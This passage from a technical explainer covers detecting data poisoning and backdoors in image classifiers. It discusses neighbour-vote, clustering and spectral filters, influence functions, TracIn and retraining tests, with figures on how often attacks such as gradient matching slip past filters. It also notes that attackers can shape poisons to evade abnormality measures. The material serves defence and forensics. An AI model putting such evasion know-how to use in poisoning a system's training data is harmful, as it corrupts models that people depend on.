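Maini and colleagues also looked for memorisation in individual units by switching off the most influential channels or weights one by one until the network's prediction for a given image changed. This took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for clean ones, and these units were scattered over many layers. A few units may therefore store each mislabelled image. But if the network fits mislabelled images with smaller margins, fewer removals would change their predictions even without specialised units. Comparing clean and mislabelled images with equal margins would distinguish between the two explanations.

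In a further experiment, they assigned each training image a few units that were active only when the network processed that image. Switching off these units after training reduced accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99% to 3%, and on clean training images from 99.9% to 90.8%. This shows that training can confine memorisation to chosen units, though ordinary training may not do so. It also suggests a test for poisoning. If a network trained this way fits the poisons mainly through their own units, which are off for a new image, it should still classify the target correctly.

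Later work has not settled on a particular depth. *SoK*, a 2023 review, concludes that memorisation can be localised but finds no clear consensus on the details. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) tested 12 language classification tasks and found that where a transformer memorises false labels depends on the task.

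## How to find the training examples responsible

An investigator who knows the layer where a classification goes wrong still has to find the training examples that caused the error, and can search for them by position or by effect. Some attacks put the poisons in unusual places in feature space, where a filter can find them before anyone has noticed a misclassified target. To search by effect, the investigator starts with a misclassified target and estimates how far each training example pushed that target towards the poison class.

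### A vote among neighbours

Peri and colleagues' filter finds the k nearest neighbours of each training image, using Euclidean distance between penultimate-layer features. If another label is more common among the neighbours than the image's own label, the filter drops the image from the training set. For example, if an image of a frog has features close to those of airplane images, most of its neighbours are labelled "airplane", so the filter drops it.

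If k is too small, the poisons can protect one another. Suppose five poisoned frogs surround a target airplane, with ordinary airplanes further out. The four nearest neighbours of each poison are then the other four poisons. With k = 7, a poison keeps its label by 4 votes to 3. With k = 11, it loses by 4 to 7, and the filter removes it. Peri and colleagues therefore want k to exceed twice the number of poisons. (Nine neighbours would be enough here, because a poison doesn't vote for itself.)

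The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but a large k is safe up to a point. Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the size of the largest class. With a larger k, the neighbours of an ordinary airplane can include every other airplane and just as many frogs, so the filter starts to discard good images. More attacks also got past the filter when the target's true class had less than about 70% as many images as the others, because there were too few airplanes to outvote the frogs. Duplicating the smaller class's images before the vote almost completely solved this.

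Peri and colleagues tested the neighbour-vote filter on poisons from attacks that had all worked without a defence. One test used 16 sets of 50 colliding poisons, made for the small AlexNet of the 2018 fine-tuning experiments. With k = 5,000, the filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and none of the attacks succeeded afterwards. A simpler filter, which removes the images furthest from their class average, removed only 395 of the poisons. Another test used 102 sets of five polytope poisons. With k = 50, the neighbour-vote filter removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images, while the simpler filter removed 509 poisons and 9.1% of the clean images.

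In both experiments the features came from a network trained only on clean data. A network trained on the poisons may have moved them in among the images that share their label, and the vote would then match that label. A defender who suspects the whole dataset may have no clean network to use. But a clean network helps in understanding the attack, because the vote shows where the poisons lay before any network had fitted their labels. The polytope result shows this even for networks whose weights the attacker had not seen.

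### Clusters and outlying directions

Two other filters, both designed for backdoors, look for a group of unusual images within each label. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues train a network on the suspect data and record the last hidden layer's activations for every training image. They compress the activations to a few dimensions and split each label's images into two clusters. They assume that the network uses different features to give clean and poisoned images the same label. It recognises a clean speed-limit sign by its own features, and a relabelled stop sign by the features of a stop sign together with the trigger.

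The clustering method always returns two clusters, even for clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them contains poisons. Chen and colleagues suggest checking whether one cluster is much smaller than the other, or how well two clusters fit the data compared with one. They also suggest a slower test, in which the defender retrains the network without the suspect cluster and uses the new network to classify the images in it. If most of them get a label different from their training label, such as "stop sign", the cluster is probably poisoned. In their experiments on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the method almost always put more than 99% of the poisons in a different cluster from the clean data.

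Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each label, they subtract the average features μ from every image's features h(x) and find the direction v along which the results vary most. The suspicion score of an image is

((h(x) − μ)·v)²

The method removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisons expected, and retrains the network from random weights. The assumption is that the trigger shifts all the poisons the same way, by enough to dominate the variation among images with the same label. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, describes the method the same way.

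Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the label's images and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The required distance between the averages grows as the poison becomes rarer, from about 11σ when 5% of the label's images are poisoned to about 24σ when 1% are.

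The method can work even when the averages are much closer together than this bound requires. In one of the paper's examples, backdoored airplanes labelled "bird" shifted the label's average features by 6.2 units. If there were 500 of them and 5,000 clean birds, as in the paper's plot of scores, the averages for the poisoned and clean images were about 68 units apart. The published spread of the clean birds gives a σ of about 17, for which the theorem requires 137 units. The poisoned images' scores were still clearly separated from the clean images' scores.

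*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering works poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues removed backdoors of that kind from the same dataset. These findings are compatible because a small shift shared by all the poisoned images can stand out along one direction while having little effect on the total distance between images. Tran and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images overlapped heavily when compared by the length of their feature vectors or along a random direction.

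Backdoors whose poisons have correct labels are a bigger problem for both assumptions. The attacker adds the trigger only to genuine images of the poison class, so the network can also recognise them by their ordinary features. *SAGE* includes four such attacks on CIFAR-10. Activation clustering reduced the success rate of one, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images by five percentage points. In the other three, the attacker uses a fixed trigger and carefully chooses which images to put it on. Clustering left their success rates almost unchanged, at 89% to 94%. A robust version of the spectral method did better against two of these, but they still succeeded 56% and 76% of the time.

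The attacker doesn't deliberately add a shared pattern to triggerless poisons. Colliding poisons all lie near the target, though, so they could produce an outlying direction in a clean network's features. But 50 poisons are only 1% of a CIFAR-10 class, and few classes are likely to lie 24σ apart.

### Poisons that do not collide

Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their filter depends on the clustering that collision and polytope attacks produce. MetaPoison and gradient matching can work without placing the poisons near the target, so their poisons should get past its neighbour vote. Geiping and colleagues provide some support for this. Their outlier filter barely beat chance when it discarded 500 of the 5,000 images in a class. It did no better when it discarded 1,000, catching 467 poisons on average when random removal would have caught 400. But this filter did not use a neighbour vote,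 and 40% of the class was poisoned, which makes it hard for any filter to treat the poisons as outliers.

*SAGE* tests the neighbour vote. Each CIFAR-10 training set contained 500 poisons, and k was 5,000, well over twice that number. The table shows averages over 20 trials with pixel changes of at most 16 steps.

| Attack | Poisons removed, of 500 | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
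|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 85 | 25% | 10% |
| Bullseye polytope | 176 | 100% | 0% |
| Gradient matching | 39 | 95% | 10% |

The filter found the fewest poisons in the gradient-matching attack, which is consistent with the objection. But it still found 39 among the roughly 225 images it discarded, and a random choice of 225 would have included only two or three. Some gradient-matching poisons therefore lie among images of another class. The number found rose from 19 to 56 as the pixel limit rose from 8 to 22, so larger alterations apparently move more poisons there.

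Most of the collision attack's poisons also passed, which is more surprising because 799 of 800 had failed in the earlier experiment. Many of them may never have collided, since the attack succeeded at most 35% of the time even without a defence and had a strict pixel limit. Peri and colleagues' poisons had no firm limit and contained a faint overlay of the target. In a bullseye attack, only the poisons' average has to match the target, so individual poisons can lie elsewhere.

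The source of the features may matter too. *SAGE* does not specify which network supplied them for the neighbour vote, but the filter discarded an average of 186 to 188 clean images in all nine combinations of attack and pixel limit. Those counts would probably have varied more if a separate network had been trained on each poisoned dataset, so a single fixed network is the more likely source. If the attacker used a different network, a collision in that network would only partly carry over to the one used for the filter.

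The last column of the table shows that the attack nearly always failed after the filter removed 39 gradient-matching poisons, even though 461 remained. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* offers an explanation. It tested different combinations of poisons to find the smallest subset responsible for an attack's success. When the victim trained from scratch, this subset was about 8% of the poisons, which would be 40 out of 500. In transfer learning, it was about 90%. The paper argues that few images can match the target's gradient over a whole network when the attacker may change them only slightly, while many can match the much smaller gradient of the last layer.

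A comparison in *SAGE* supports the idea that it matters which poisons a filter removes. With a pixel limit of 22, the neighbour vote removed 56 gradient-matching poisons on average, and the attack then succeeded in 5% of trials. Another filter, Meta-Sift, removed 59, but the attack still succeeded in 60% of trials. With 20 trials for each filter, the difference in success rates is unlikely to be due to chance.

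Some of the fall from 95% to 10% may not be due to filtering. The undefended networks in the gradient-matching tests were about 95% accurate on clean images, while the networks trained after the neighbour vote were about 90% accurate. Removing fewer than 250 of 50,000 images could hardly lower accuracy by five points, so the two groups were probably trained under different settings, and the attack may work less well under the second group's settings. The networks trained after Meta-Sift were slightly less accurate than those trained after the neighbour vote, so the difference in settings does not explain why the two filters gave such different results.

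*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* also proposes EPIC, a filter that works during training. It groups the images of each class by their gradients and drops any image that ends up alone, because effective poisons supposedly become isolated before the target changes class. Dropping the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence does not find these poisons. In *SAGE*'s tests with frozen features, EPIC discarded about 9,200 images and caught 374 to 481 of the 500 poisons. With gradient matching and training from scratch, it discarded about 20,000 images but caught fewer than 60 poisons on average, whereas discarding as many at random would have caught about 200. Most of the poisons were thus less isolated than ordinary images. This is expected of ineffective poisons, whose gradients resembled one another in the EPIC paper's experiments. The attacks succeeded in only 5% to 10% of trials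 afterwards, but discarding 40% of the training data could also have contributed to that.

### Comparing images with known poisons

*SAGE*'s own filter needs a few poisons that someone has already identified. By default it uses two, along with two verified clean images from each of the ten classes. For every other training image x, it computes the cosine similarity s_j(x) between its features and those of each verified image j, and then the weighted average

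p(x) = Σ_j g_j exp(τ s_j(x)) / Σ_j exp(τ s_j(x))

where g_j is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. The filter removes x if p(x) is at least 0.5. An image that is equally similar to all 22 gets 2/22, or 0.09. To reach 0.5, it has to be more similar to the poisons than to the clean images by ln(10)/τ. That is a difference of 0.18 if τ is 13.0, the value in the paper's comparison of feature sizes, but 0.65 if τ is 3.5, the value it gives elsewhere for what seems to be the same set-up.

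After this filter had removed nearly all the triggerless poisons, none of the three attacks succeeded more than 5% of the time. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean, but it removed no more than 2% of the dataset. Gradient-matching poisons can therefore lie outside the target's neighbourhood and still resemble one another, perhaps only because of how the attacker altered them.

An attacker who expects a filter can also make poisons that minimise whatever measure of abnormality it uses, as Geiping and colleagues point out in their 2021 work on training networks to resist poisons. *SAGE* suggests that attackers might make the poisons less alike, which would weaken each one somewhat, but does not test this. Data may still contain poisons even if a filter finds none.

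### Estimating each example's effect

Searching for training examples by their effect requires a specific prediction to explain. Tran and colleagues note that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors because ordinary test images show no error to explain. Once an investigator has a misclassified image, or one containing the trigger, they can use influence functions.

Let L_adv be the loss of the target with the attacker's label, as before, and L_z the loss of a training example z. The influence function that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017 estimates how L_adv would change if the victim had trained without z. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all n examples cancel. Deleting z upsets this balance, and the weights must move by about H⁻¹∇L_z/n to restore it, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. The target's loss therefore changes by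 about

(1/n) ∇L_adv · H⁻¹∇L_z

A positive value means that deleting z would make the attacker's label less likely, so z helped the attack.

The inverse Hessian gives the most weight to directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, so the estimate is fragile. Suppose a network has two weights, and the loss has curvature 4 along the first and 0.1 along the second. The target's gradient is (1, 1) and the poison's is (1, 0.2). Without the factor 1/n, the influence is 1/4 + 0.2/0.1 = 2.25, nearly all of it from the flat direction. If training stopped short of a minimum and the second curvature is −0.1, the result is 0.25 − 2 = −1.75, and the poison seems to have protected the target. Adding a constant to both curvatures can restore the right sign, but the result then depends on the constant, and is 2.24 with a constant of 0.2 and 0.42 with a constant of 1.

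Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the Hessian. Their method, TracIn, uses the earlier first-order estimate of how much one training step on z lowers L_adv. The investigator saves the weights θ_i at several points during training, along with the step sizes η_i, and adds up

Σ_i η_i ∇L_z(θ_i)·∇L_adv(θ_i)

Earlier saved points matter because once a network has fitted a poison, the gradient for that example is almost zero. Suppose the dot products for a poison are 1.4, 0.3 and 0.002 at three successive saved points, and those for an ordinary but difficult frog image are 0.1 each time. Judged by the last point alone, the frog seems 50 times as important as the poison. Summed over all three points with equal step sizes, the poison's total is 1.70 and the frog's is 0.30.

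TracIn can mislead in other ways. An example with very large gradients, such as a mislabelled image, can get a high total for many targets. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients reduces this problem but also hides real differences in strength. The total is also approximate, because it covers only the saved points and because optimisers such as Adam do not step exactly along the gradient. Finally, it describes the training run that took place, so it may not predict the effect of deleting an example, which would change all the later steps. For example, if two poisons are nearly identical, TracIn credits each with part of the movement, but without one of them the network would have fitted the other more slowly and learned more from it.

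Gradient matching also makes poisons harder to find, because only the sum of their gradients has to point in the target's direction. A poison whose gradient points elsewhere may still be needed to cancel an unwanted part of another's. A method that scores images one at a time could rank such a poison below many clean images.

More accurate estimates have recently become possible. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) combine influence functions with differentiation through the training process, aiming to predict almost exactly the effect of adding or removing training data. That would remove much of the error from approximating how training responds, but results would still vary from one training run to the next.

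### Removing the suspects and retraining

However an investigator finds the suspect images, they should test them by removing them, retraining the network and checking how it classifies the target. One retraining is not enough, because a poisoned network can classify the target correctly by chance. With some of Huang and colleagues' MetaPoison sets, about half of all networks mislabelled the target bird, so retraining without removing any poisons would also have seemed to solve the problem half the time. If removing the suspects had no effect, eight new networks would all classify such a target correctly only about once in 256 attempts. The investigator should also do a second set of runs with the same number of ordinary images removed from the poison class, because removing several hundred frogs might stop a network from labelling an airplane "frog" even if none of them was a poison.

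The result also depends on whether the investigator removes examples singly or in groups. Suppose a clean network gives the target a margin of 2.2, and ten poisons lower it by 0.5 each, to −2.8. Removing any one poison raises the margin only to −2.3, so a test that checks only whether the predicted label changes would miss all ten. Any five poisons are enough to cause the error, so the investigator has to remove six to correct it. Since training can tolerate any four of the ten, there is no unique set of responsible examples.

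Some attacks appear to be redundant, in that they can succeed without every member of a particular small group of poisons. Geiping and colleagues' five attacks on ImageNet still worked after a random half of the training data was removed. If each had needed every member of such a group, removing half the data would almost certainly have made it fail. The finding that 8% of the poisons are responsible comes from CIFAR-10, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that the size of the smallest sufficient set is a poor guide to how many poisons contribute.

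In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) test groups of training examples from the start. Their method begins with a known misclassification and groups the examples by how they affect the network's weights. It then identifies the groups that didn't contribute to the misclassification, using an unlearning step that approximates retraining without a group but takes much less computation. It discards those groups, divides the rest again and continues until only the suspected poisons remain. Working with groups avoids the problem of the ten poisons, as long as the grouping puts enough of them together. The method still relies on unlearning to imitate retraining, so fully retraining the network without the suspected poisons remains a useful check.

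Chen and colleagues' retraining test checks how the retrained network classifies the removed images, rather than how it classifies the target. This works well for relabelled stop signs. But a clean-label poison is still a picture of a frog, so a network trained without it may well classify it as a frog, and the poison would pass the test. For triggerless attacks, the investigator has to check how the retrained network classifies the target.

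Comparing the two kinds of search can also help explain an attack. If the neighbour vote in a clean network picks out the poisons and removing them corrects the target's classification, then resemblance in the penultimate layer probably played a part. If only the search by effect finds them, the poisons probably influenced the target through lower layers. TracIn can show which layers contributed most, because its total, like any dot product of gradients, splits into one term per layer. If a filter finds poisons whose removal makes no difference, it has probably detected a trace of how the attacker made them, or the poisons it missed were enough to carry out the attack.
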